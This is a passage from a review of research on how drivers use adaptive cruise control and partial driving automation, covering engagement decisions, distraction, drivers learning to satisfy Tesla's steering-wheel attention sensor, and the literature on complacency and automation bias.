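ACC does not steer, so any real improvement in steering must come from the driver, who may steer better with one less task. But the drivers chose when to use ACC, and they preferred to use it on the highway and avoided it in town, so the periods with ACC on and off cover different stretches of road. Halin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the companion paper. Randomly assigning ACC to stretches of the same highway would show whether it really improves steering.

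Drivers also drifted less within their lane when they were doing sums, although they found it harder to drive safely. Earlier studies found the same pattern. A steady lane position is therefore poor evidence that a driver is paying attention.

### Tired drivers

Fatigue also gives drivers a reason to save effort, and the evidence that tired drivers hand over to automation is stronger. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) put two groups through a monotonous 35-minute drive. Only one group could choose to use automation, and in that group, drivers who were already tired at the start were more likely to use it.

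Having the automation available relieved neither fatigue nor stress, and using it increased drivers' distress, especially in those prone to fatigue.

This experiment differs from the one in Liège in important ways. The system drove the car fully, so switching it on saved far more effort than ACC would. Its tired drivers had too little to do on a dull road, rather than too much from doing sums in traffic. Neubauer and colleagues also measured how tired people were at the start instead of randomly choosing whom to tire, so people who arrived tired may have differed in other ways that made automation attractive.

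Data from real roads point weakly in the same direction. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) followed ten drivers in the Netherlands who used a Tesla or a BMW for a month without automation and then for about two months with ACC and lane keeping available. They drove manually for 40.0% of their highway time in the first half hour of a trip and 27.5% in the next half hour.

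Stapel and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason for the decline. However, only longer trips have a second half hour, and those trips probably include more long, uninterrupted stretches of highway. The decline did not continue later in the trip, as it should if growing fatigue were the cause. Time of day had no clear effect either, although people are sleepier at some hours than at others.

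In *Drivers' usage of driving automation systems in different contexts*, Karlsson and Novakazi (2023) asked 549 people in China, Germany, Spain and the United States who had at least ACC in their cars how often they used it in nine situations, including when they were tired and when the drive was monotonous. Reported use differed with the driver's state, as it did with traffic and weather. But none of the nine situations involved a demanding mental task, and the drivers in Liège showed that people can report using ACC to cope with load without using it more on average.

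### Switching on and off on real roads

The effect of traffic in the simulator matches what drivers do in their own cars. The most detailed account is *Effects of the driving context on the usage of Automated Driver Assistance* (Orlovska, Novakazi and colleagues, 2020), which draws on seven months of recordings from 132 Volvos and interviews with 12 of the drivers. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, so they may have been more interested in the technology than most people.

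The drivers used ACC on 81.2% of trips longer than 50 km but on only 14.1% of trips of 15 km or less. They tended to switch it on within the first 15 km of a long trip, yet they seldom used it when the whole trip was that short. One explanation is that setting up ACC takes a fixed amount of effort, which is worthwhile only if the driver can then leave it on for a while. Another is that drivers reach a motorway sooner on long trips. Both probably play a part, since the interviewed drivers preferred open roads and flowing traffic.

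In towns, the drivers complained that they had to switch the system on and off too often. One said they still had to slow down manually at every roundabout and brake for cyclists and pedestrians. Some also disliked Pilot Assist, Volvo's combination of ACC and steering support, because keeping the constant pressure it required on the wheel felt like more work than steering. These complaints support the second prediction, at least for roads where the driver has to intervene often.

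Drivers also switched ACC off because of how the car behaved. ACC left a gap that other cars cut into, then braked to open a new gap, which another car filled. Drivers overrode or deactivated the system to avoid falling back. ACC also accelerated when the car ahead turned off the road, even if the light ahead was red. One driver needed a second or two to regain control.

Halin and colleagues describe a similar finding from a 2021 study of everyday driving by Gershon and colleagues. Drivers frequently switched between levels of automation, often when there was no immediate danger, because the system did not behave as they expected or preferred.

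The Dutch drivers also varied their use of automation with the traffic. On roads with limits below 70 km/h, they used it less than 8% of the time. On highways, they used ACC and lane keeping together most in stop-and-go traffic and above 80 km/h, and least in congestion that was still moving. The BMW allowed lane keeping without ACC, and its drivers often used it that way at 30 to 80 km/h. Stapel and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable traffic reduces drivers' trust in the car's speed control but not in its steering.

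Dense traffic makes driving more demanding, but it also makes ACC less suitable, so these results are not evidence that cognitive load makes people avoid ACC. A driver who switches it off when cars keep cutting in may have judged its limits correctly. The Liège experiment used sums to change the demand on the driver without changing the road, so despite its small size it tests the question better than any of the road studies.

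If drivers often switched on automation to make room for other activities, those activities should be more common while it is on. In NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 people borrowed cars for four weeks each and drove 216,585 miles, about a third of those miles with both speed and steering automation active. They did other things while driving, but this was not related to whether the automation was on. This is only indirect evidence about cognitive load, because cameras can record a driver picking up a phone but not worrying about work.

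Habit seems to affect ACC use much more than any effect of load that the Liège experiment could have missed. Among the Volvo drivers, the heaviest users had ACC on during 54.6% of their trips and the lightest during 6.3%, in the same region and similar weather. Xiong (2013), in *Quantifying Drivers' Use of In-Vehicle Systems*, likewise sorted ACC users into conservative, moderately risky and risky groups by how they used it. These habits also seem to form early. The Dutch drivers, who were new to Level 2 automation, did not change how much they used it over the first six weeks, then drove manually somewhat more.

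## What drivers do with the attention that automation frees

Mental load seems to have little influence on whether drivers switch ACC on. Automation's effect on the driver's load and attention matters mainly for the decision to monitor. A driver who no longer has to hold a speed or stay in lane could use the spare attention to watch the traffic more closely or to read messages.

### Does ACC leave drivers with attention to spare?

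Early simulator studies disagreed about whether ACC frees drivers' attention, and Young and Stanton (2004) tried to find out why in *Taking the load off*. In 1997, Stanton and two colleagues had reported that drivers did better at an extra visual task with ACC on, which suggested that they had attention to spare. But everyone in that study drove manually before using ACC, so the improvement may have come from practice. When Young and Stanton repeated the comparison in 2002 with a better design, ACC made no difference. Two other teams had found in 1995 that ACC did not change drivers' ratings of their workload.

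Young and Stanton had two explanations for these null results. One was that steering took so much effort that it hid any relief ACC provided. The other was that the car ahead always kept a constant speed. Experienced drivers can follow such a car almost without thinking, so ACC could save them little effort.

They tested each explanation with a separate group of 12 licensed drivers. Everyone drove for ten minutes manually, ten with ACC, ten with automatic steering, and ten with both. A visual task was available throughout, and drivers worked on it only when they felt they had time.

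In the first experiment, the road was straight and the car ahead kept a constant speed. Drivers rated the drive as less demanding with ACC, but they did not get significantly more answers right. In the second, the road had bends and the car ahead repeatedly braked without warning from 112 km/h to 48 km/h. The average number of correct answers rose from 125 in manual driving to 147 with ACC. ACC therefore seems to free some attention, mainly in traffic that keeps changing speed.

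The first experiment is also a reason to be careful with questionnaires, since drivers reported relief but performed no better. Neither experiment found fewer lane excursions with ACC than without it, which weakens the case that ACC improves steering. That case rested on the steadier lane keeping in the Liège experiment.

### Free eyes

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with ACC and 22.7 with highly automated driving, in which the car also steers. In 12 studies, some of which were also among the 32, drivers did tasks on a display inside the car at their own pace. They completed 12% more tasks with ACC than in manual driving, and 161% more with highly automated driving.

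These averages are uncertain. Eight of the 12 display studies came from Stanton and his co-authors, including the 1997 study in which drivers always did the ACC condition second. Without that study, the average for ACC falls from 112% to 109%. The results for high automation range from 155% to 533%, and the highest comes from a study with only ten drivers. We can safely say that automatic steering makes a much bigger difference than ACC, but not exactly how much bigger.

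Steering probably explains the gap. A person who steers has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every three seconds or so, even with ACC. Automatic steering removes that need, so the driver can look at a screen for much longer. Results from tasks that drivers can do without looking support this explanation, and suggest that automation frees a driver's eyes more than their mind. In one study, drivers judged sentences and memorised words over a hands-free phone about equally well with and without ACC. De Winter and colleagues found no significant benefit from either kind of automation in tasks like these, although few studies had used them.

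Experimenters assigned the display tasks, so the results show what drivers can do rather than what they choose to do. Other studies in the review gave drivers a choice. In a 2012 simulator experiment, people used a DVD player 2.6% of the time when driving manually, 4.0% with ACC and 32.5% with high automation. On a test track, six of 12 people texted or emailed in a highly automated car, compared with one or two of 12 with ACC, though the ACC drives were only about half as long. In another test-track study, eight of 30 people fell asleep even though experimenters had warned them that the automatic steering might fail and that they would then have to take over.

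The evidence from public roads on ACC alone was contradictory. In a European field trial, drivers were about three times as likely to be doing something else with ACC on as when driving manually. The 66 drivers in an American trial spent 19% of their time on other activities whether ACC was on or off.

### The same workload but fewer looks at the road

Many of the highly automated cars in these experiments existed only in simulators. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) compares manual driving with Level 2 automation, which people can already buy, across 41 studies with 1,482 participants in total.

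They expressed each difference in standard deviations, which let them combine studies that measured different things. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive number in the table means the measure was higher with automation.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
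| Secondary tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Secondary tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Secondary tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The result for glances is the most reliable. Small studies with striking results can distort a meta-analysis if researchers publish them more readily than studies that find nothing. Vasta and Biondi found signs of this bias in the results for workload and secondary tasks, but not for glances. Drivers looked at the instrument panel more with automation on, and some of those looks may have been checks on the system. But they also looked more at other places off the road, such as the scenery.

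The result for secondary tasks is much weaker. It depends on three groups of drivers in simulators, and the difference on real roads was not statistically significant. In most of the road studies, though, researchers watched the drivers or restricted the use of devices such as phones, so drivers had little chance to be distracted.

Vasta and Biondi explain the overall pattern by self-regulation. People try to keep their mental load at a comfortable level, so when driving becomes dull they look for something else to do, just as some drivers pick up a phone at a red light. Their total load then stays about the same, although less of it comes from driving.

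This cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the experiments gave drivers nothing else to do. If automation made driving much easier, those drivers should have reported a clearly lower workload with it, but they rated manual and automated driving almost the same (a difference of 0.06). When drivers had a secondary task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (a difference of 0.58).

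Lane centering may therefore replace the work of steering with the work of supervising, which is about as tiring but doesn't require the driver to look at the road every few seconds. That would make a screen easier to use without making the drive feel easier. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that automation helps with visual tasks but hardly at all with spoken ones. It is still a guess, because only five of the studies with workload ratings included a secondary task.

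In two studies that Vasta and Biondi review, only drivers who were already familiar with the automation did more secondary tasks while using it. A single session with beginners could easily miss this increase, so researchers have to follow the same drivers for weeks.

### A month with the car

The best-known studies of this kind come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers lent cars to volunteers for about a month and filmed them driving.

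The first comparison involved 20 people, ten driving a Range Rover Evoque with ACC and ten driving a Volvo S90 with both ACC and Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) now opens with a correction explaining that IIHS found errors in the coding of the Volvo videos and had all of them recoded. IIHS also withdrew the Range Rover results, which had not gone through the same checks, and planned to publish them separately. This left a before-and-after comparison of ten Volvo drivers rather than a comparison of two systems.

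According to the corrected figures, these ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The corrected paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), defines disengagement as handling electronics or having both hands off the wheel, so it does not include daydreaming or looking at the scenery.

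The ratios also don't show how common the behaviour was. Hands-off driving increases 17-fold when a driver goes from doing it 0.1% of the time to 1.7%, and also when a driver goes from 1% to 17%, but the second case is much more worrying.

*Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) compared the first and second halves of a four-week trial with ten drivers. The odds of drivers being disengaged from driving rose more with ACC than in manual driving, but the odds of handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel rose only in manual driving. The increase with ACC must therefore have come from other electronics, perhaps the car's own screen. Drivers using ACC still have to steer, so they have good reason to keep a hand on the wheel. The study is weak evidence that ACC alone makes people careless.

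*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes the Volvo study after it had grown to 29 drivers in three groups. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection. The first group drove before either update, the second after an improvement to the lane centering, and the third after a further change to the system's attention reminders. All three groups did more distracting things when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

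The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was highly distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the nine drivers in the third group were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. This figure covers only those nine, though people sometimes quote it for all 29 drivers.

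The study cannot show whether the new attention reminders made drivers worse, because the type of driver changed along with the software. For the third group, the researchers had recruited only people who did a lot of motorway driving, where Pilot Assist works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have relaxed sooner because they saw the system work well so often.

### Learning to satisfy a sensor

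The fourth study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), looked at how drivers respond to car features meant to make them pay attention. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

At that time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored the driver only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, a message and a flashing blue light prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could also respond by tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial on the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, the warnings became louder and more urgent, and finally the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

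The 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

By the fourth week, drivers received 26% more initial reminders per 1,000 miles than in the first week, but 64% fewer escalated warnings. The share of reminders that escalated had therefore fallen by about 71%. An engineer who saw only the car's records might take this as good news, because drivers were responding faster and rarely needed a second warning.

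The videos, however, showed that from ten seconds before a warning until ten seconds after it, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after a warning stopped. Some had learned how long they could ignore the car, and they interrupted what they were doing just long enough to avoid further warnings.

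This is what one would expect, because a nudge of the wheel ended the warning whether or not the driver looked up. A driver who was watching the road with one hand resting lightly on the wheel could still get a warning, and about half of all warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers therefore had plenty of evidence that the system responded to force on the wheel and none that it responded to where they were looking. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers can come to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

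The warnings may still have helped, since drivers quickly changed their behaviour in response and an interruption every few miles could prevent a very long lapse. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure. The study also describes behaviour around warnings, when drivers were most likely to have their hands off the wheel, so it doesn't measure how attentive they were for the rest of the trip. A camera that follows the driver's eyes would measure something closer to attention, though drivers might learn to satisfy that too.

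### Compared with what?

A driver who texts with automation on might have texted anyway. To find out, researchers need to know what the same person does on the same road without automation. Most field studies instead compare periods when drivers used the system with periods when they chose to turn it off, and those periods can differ in many other ways.

Comparing how much drivers text with automation on and off can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone drives for 100 minutes in light traffic, texting for ten of them, and 100 minutes in heavy traffic, texting for two. In each kind of traffic, they text at the same rate whether automation is on or off. They use automation for 90 of the light-traffic minutes and 30 of the heavy-traffic ones. They will then text for 8% of the time with automation on and 3% of the time with it off. Traffic explains the whole difference,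 because they use automation mostly in light traffic, where they text more. Without automation, they would still text for 6% of the whole drive.

To deal with this problem, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, lent cars from Tesla, Volvo, Nissan and Cadillac to 30 Utah commuters who had never used Level 2 automation. The researchers encouraged the drivers to use it on the motorway whenever they felt comfortable during the six to eight weeks of the loan, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive manually. They compared that day with another day of similar weather from the same week. The video coders covered the part of the screen showing whether automation was on, so that their expectations could not influence what they recorded.

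Cooper and colleagues found that drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall when using automation than when they had chosen to drive manually, much as other studies had found. Compared with days without automation, only listening to the radio increased significantly. Drivers also showed more signs of tiredness during automation than during self-chosen manual driving, but not significantly more than on the days without automation.

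The likely reason is the same as in the example. Drivers used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, and they probably put their phones away at the same moments. Also as in the example, texting on the control days was between its levels in automated driving and in manual driving that drivers chose themselves.

Drivers also handled their phones more over the weeks, whether or not they were using automation. Part of the change over time in the IIHS studies could likewise come from people getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras, since phone handling in the ACC study rose only in manual driving.

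Traffic can explain why drivers do more secondary tasks with automation on than off, but it does not easily explain why the first two Volvo groups in the IIHS research became more distracted with Pilot Assist over the month, unless they also began to use it in easier conditions. IIHS also counted driving with both hands off the wheel, which Cooper and colleagues did not treat as a secondary task. The Utah drivers, like the Tesla drivers, received more and more warnings from their cars as the weeks passed. Some got several a minute and silenced them with light pressure on the wheel or a quick look at the road.

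The Utah study's thirty drivers were too few to rule out a moderate increase in texting. They had also received thorough training, including an hour of supervised practice on the road, which ordinary buyers rarely get. They knew a camera was filming them, but so did the drivers in the IIHS studies.

Larger and longer studies have had mixed results. Vasta and Biondi list a 2021 paper by Dunn and colleagues that covers two groups. With automation on, the smaller group, of 30 people, was more likely to do visual or manual secondary tasks, but the larger group, probably the 120 drivers from NHTSA's study, was not. Another study followed 19 drivers for up to a year. Automation did not change how likely they were to do secondary tasks overall, but they browsed on their phones more and spent more time looking away from the road.

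### Are beginners more attentive with automation on?

Some researchers have reported that partial automation makes drivers pay more attention. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020) describes a University of Utah experiment in which 71 people, most of them new to Level 2 systems, drove on two motorways with and without automation. With automation on, they responded more slowly to the signals in a detection response task and missed more of them. They also showed less parietal alpha activity, a brain rhythm that the researchers used to measure arousal. The researchers concluded that the drivers were paying more attention to the road and the car, which left less for the signals.

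More than 80% of the drivers also said they would not feel comfortable using the system without watching it closely. That is sensible, and people plausibly do supervise an unfamiliar machine with care.

But slow responses are ambiguous because, as Vasta and Biondi point out, people also respond slowly when they have too little to do and their minds drift. Their review includes later papers on what appear to be the same 71 drivers, since the numbers of men and women and the average ages match. Those papers report no overall difference between manual and automated driving in response times, heart rate or brain activity, though in one of them response times increased more quickly during a drive with automation on. The evidence is therefore weak both for extra attention and for beginners losing attention straight away.

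The experiment also left drivers little opportunity to be distracted. They could not use their phones, and an investigator sat beside them throughout. The results are some evidence of how well a new user can supervise the system with nothing else to do, but very little evidence of how well an owner would supervise it alone a year later.

### Do drivers save their phones for safer moments?

Automation may do less harm than one would expect from the amount of phone use if drivers use their phones mostly when the road is quiet. Cooper and colleagues take this view, suggesting that drivers stay alert enough to move in and out of automation as the demands of the road change. Texting on an open motorway is probably less dangerous than texting in a lane closure, and a driver who knows the difference is exercising some judgement.

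Drivers judge when it is safe to look away by what they can see. Heavy traffic and roadworks are easy to spot, but a lorry ahead can hide a stopped car, and many ACC systems will not brake for one. At 110 km/h, a car covers 61 metres during a two-second glance at a phone. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens treat a single glance of more than two seconds as a distraction risk, but they assume manual driving.

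Drivers who look down only when ACC seems unlikely to fail may encounter fewer failures while distracted, but they are more likely to miss any that occur. If ACC is half as likely to fail at the moments a driver chooses, but the phone makes the driver ten times as likely to miss a failure, the expected loss during those moments is still five times as high. None of these field studies measured both effects, so they cannot show whether drivers' timing makes up for their inattention.

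## Complacency: when checking falls too low

Drivers in several field studies looked away from the road more as they got used to partial automation. That can be reasonable, because a reliable machine needs less checking. Complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. To call someone complacent, a researcher therefore needs to know how often the person looks and how often they should look. The second is much harder to establish.

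### Complacency and its neighbours

People often use "complacency" for almost any lapse of attention around a machine, whatever its cause. Suppose the drive home ends every evening in a queue that ACC handles badly. A driver who knows this and still reads messages on the way there is complacent, while one who is sure that ACC will brake for the queue over-trusts it.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare events the longer they watch for them, even when they are trying hard. After an hour of watching an empty motorway, a determined driver may take longer to notice a stopped car than at the start. This decline differs from boredom, the unpleasant feeling of having too little to do, because a bored driver may still notice every brake light. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible, although many high-stakes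 jobs depend on it.

Automation bias means following a system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act on evidence because the system gave no prompt. A driver makes an error of commission if they see a "road closed" sign but turn into the road because the navigation system recommends it. They make an error of omission if they see brake lights ahead but wait for a warning tone before braking. Omissions can also come from complacency, when a person never looks at the available evidence.

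In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle rather than shutting it down.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

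The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed low or high throughout, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at catching its failures than those in the group whose reliability varied.

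When a machine's performance varies, people have a reason to keep checking it, because how well it worked ten minutes ago is a poor guide to how well it is working now. They don't get that reminder from a machine that performs consistently, even if it performs badly.

Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore not hard to see, but people missed them when other tasks competed for their attention.

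Mental load has its clearest role in monitoring. In the Liège experiment, doing sums had no detectable effect on the decision to engage ACC, but in the flight simulation, extra tasks strongly affected how well people monitored. However, those tasks, tracking and fuel management, occupy the eyes and hands as well as the mind, so the simulation doesn't isolate cognitive load. Someone correcting a drifting target can't read a gauge at the same time. Repeating the simulation with spoken arithmetic in place of the manual tasks would show how much of the effect comes from mental load alone.

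Real aircraft systems also fail far less often than the automation in most experiments, which has to fail repeatedly to produce enough data. Two later studies addressed this by including only one automation failure in three sessions, while participants again flew by hand and monitored several displays. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring. It got worse as they gained experience with the system and was poorest on the most demanding displays. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well.

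### Where attention goes

The most influential explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention.

In the flight simulation, the person has to correct a drifting target immediately and can see the correction work. The automated task needs no immediate action, and most looks at it find nothing wrong, so attention moves towards the manual tasks. When the automation fails, the person is probably looking elsewhere. Some researchers call this learned carelessness, because every skipped look that does no harm makes the next one easier to skip. Automation bias can develop in a similar way. Once a system has given an answer, the person pays less attention to other information that might contradict it.

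Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice does not overcome it. In a 1998 study, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, far fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had worked without the device.

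This makes sense if people learn complacency. Ordinary practice with a reliable machine makes a pilot better at recognising faults, but it also includes thousands of hours in which not checking the automation has no bad consequences, and this teaches the pilot not to check.

Instructions have a similar weakness. Telling people to check the automation may change their intentions, but a few minutes later the drifting target still needs correcting and the automated gauge still looks fine. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Some training has nevertheless reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission, and training specifically about automation bias has reduced omissions among student pilots. Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions has also reduced the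 bias.

A computer simulation suggests that complacency doesn't require a careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a model in which simple linked units learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and variable reliability, and the improvement in monitoring when people periodically get control back. This weakens the inference that an operator who misses a failure must be overconfident or lazy, though it doesn't prove that human attention works the way the model does.

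### Watching a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that people are bad at monitoring, and not only because of competing tasks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

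Research on vigilance suggested that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody still has to notice when it stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, the Tesla drivers who nudged the steering wheel to silence a reminder could do so without watching the road.

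In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only one thing to monitor did very well. This shows that people can monitor attentively for a while, but it is little evidence that they can do so for a career, because a laboratory session with enough failures to measure is much easier to monitor than a night shift on which nothing goes wrong. The result therefore conflicts with Bainbridge less than it may seem to.

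Operators may also be unable to tell whether the automation is right. If engineers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a system an "impossible task". The problem applies less to ACC, since any competent driver can see when the gap to the car ahead is closing too fast.

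Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. This happened on a China Airlines flight that lost power in one engine. The autopilot lowered the left wing to keep the aircraft on course, which hid the problem from the crew. When the autopilot disengaged, the aircraft rolled to the right and went into a steep descent that damaged it extensively.

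Bainbridge also argues that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may become a beginner again. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too much and makes the process oscillate around the target. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely need it. Operators need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Some who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

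A person who takes over after a failure therefore needs unusual skill but has had little practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the most spending on training.

Loss of skill can also make monitoring worse, even when people check just as often. Someone who no longer remembers how a process normally behaves may look at a faulty one and see nothing wrong. A driver using only ACC still steers and probably brakes manually every day in town, so they should lose skill more slowly than plant operators who almost never take control.

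### When looking less is correct

The main objection to research on complacency is that people may be right to check a reliable machine less often. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can identify complacency without first working out how often an ideal operator would check. Even an ideal operator would miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

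Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, call complacency a folk model, an everyday explanation that sounds scientific but only replaces one label with another. An investigator may say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and then offer the missed warning as evidence of complacency. No observation could show this to be wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel also object that people stretch such explanations to situations they were never meant to cover. They would rather have researchers study what people do than infer hidden states of mind.

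*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that human factors research often treats variation in how people work as a liability to control, even though few of the field's usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. An operator who departs from a fixed schedule of checks may be adapting sensibly to what the system is doing.

A simple rule can supply the missing standard. Let p be the chance that there is a fault the machine has not dealt with, L the loss if nobody catches it, d the chance that a look catches it in time, and c the cost of looking, which is mostly the harm to whatever else the person is doing. Without a look, the expected loss is p × L. With a look, it is c + p × (1 − d) × L, since some faults still get past. The look is worth its cost when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

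p × d × L > c

This invented example is based loosely on the flight simulation. A malfunction occurs in one minute out of ten, and someone must catch it within that minute. A missed malfunction loses 100 points. Each look catches 80% of the malfunctions present but loses 1 point, because the target drifts in the meantime. One automated monitor handles 70% of malfunctions and another handles 95%.

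| | 70% reliable | 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Faults left for the person, per 1,000 minutes | 30 | 5 |
| Expected benefit of one look | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Total cost of looking every minute, per 1,000 minutes | 1,600 points | 1,100 points |
| Total cost of never looking, per 1,000 minutes | 3,000 points | 500 points |

The operator should check the less reliable monitor every minute, catching 80% of its failures, but should never check the more reliable one, and so will catch none of its failures. An experimenter who compared only the detection rates would call the operator of the more reliable monitor complacent, although both operators chose the better policy for their monitor.

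The stakes matter as much as the reliability. If missing a malfunction loses the operator 1,000 points instead of 100, a look is worth 24 points with the first monitor and 4 points with the second, so the operator should look every minute with either one.

Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best pattern of looks for a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. This pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. Compared against it, data from an earlier experiment showed that people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but became more efficient over time. Complacency should make monitoring less efficient over time, since people need time to learn that they can rely on a machine. Complacency may therefore not be the reason their monitoring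 fell short of the best pattern.

People can be good at deciding where to look when a display gives them useful cues. In a recent repeat of a classic experiment, participants watched six dials and pressed a key when any pointer crossed a threshold. They were more or less likely to look at a dial depending on its pointer's angle and speed, rather than checking each dial on a fixed schedule. An automated system that fails silently gives its user no such cue to check it.

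Operators also have to estimate p, and like drivers they learn slowly about rare failures. In the example, the 95% reliable monitor leaves a fault in one minute out of 200. Over four half-hour sessions, 55% of operators would have no such fault, and the others would learn of theirs only if they noticed it or suffered the loss. If an operator follows the rule perfectly but with a badly mistaken estimate, the problem is over-trust, even though the result is too little checking.

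The objection is much weaker for drivers, because looking at the road takes little effort and can prevent serious harm. In the earlier invented example, ACC fails once in 100 trips and a collision costs €50,000. If a trip lasts half an hour, it contains 600 three-second periods, each with a 1 in 60,000 chance of a failure. If looking at the road during one of these periods prevents 90% of the collisions that failures would otherwise cause, each look is worth €0.75. A driver would have to value reading messages at €900 an hour to justify not looking, or at €90 an hour if ACC failed a tenth as often. These figures are too high if a later glance could still prevent the collision, but little reading would be worthwhile unless they were far too high.

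### Findings that survive the objection

The finding that people missed more failures when automation had constant rather than variable reliability holds up fairly well. Parasuraman and colleagues included both low and high reliability in the constant condition, and the variable condition alternated between the same two levels. Average reliability was therefore roughly similar, so the difference can't be explained simply by operators sensibly checking reliable automation less often. Operators may have good reason to check variable automation more often, to find out how reliable it currently is, but those whose automation is always unreliable have just as much reason to check.

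People also reliably miss more automation failures when they have competing tasks, but it is less clear whether this shows a mistake. Checking the automation takes attention away from the other tasks, so an ideal operator would check less when busy. Load can therefore make failures more dangerous even when everyone is dividing their attention sensibly, and the fault then lies with whoever gave one person so much to do. Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect monitoring, along with the automation's reliability and consistency.

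Some errors of commission also still count as failures. The pilots who shut down an engine failed by their own standard, because they had said they would do something else.

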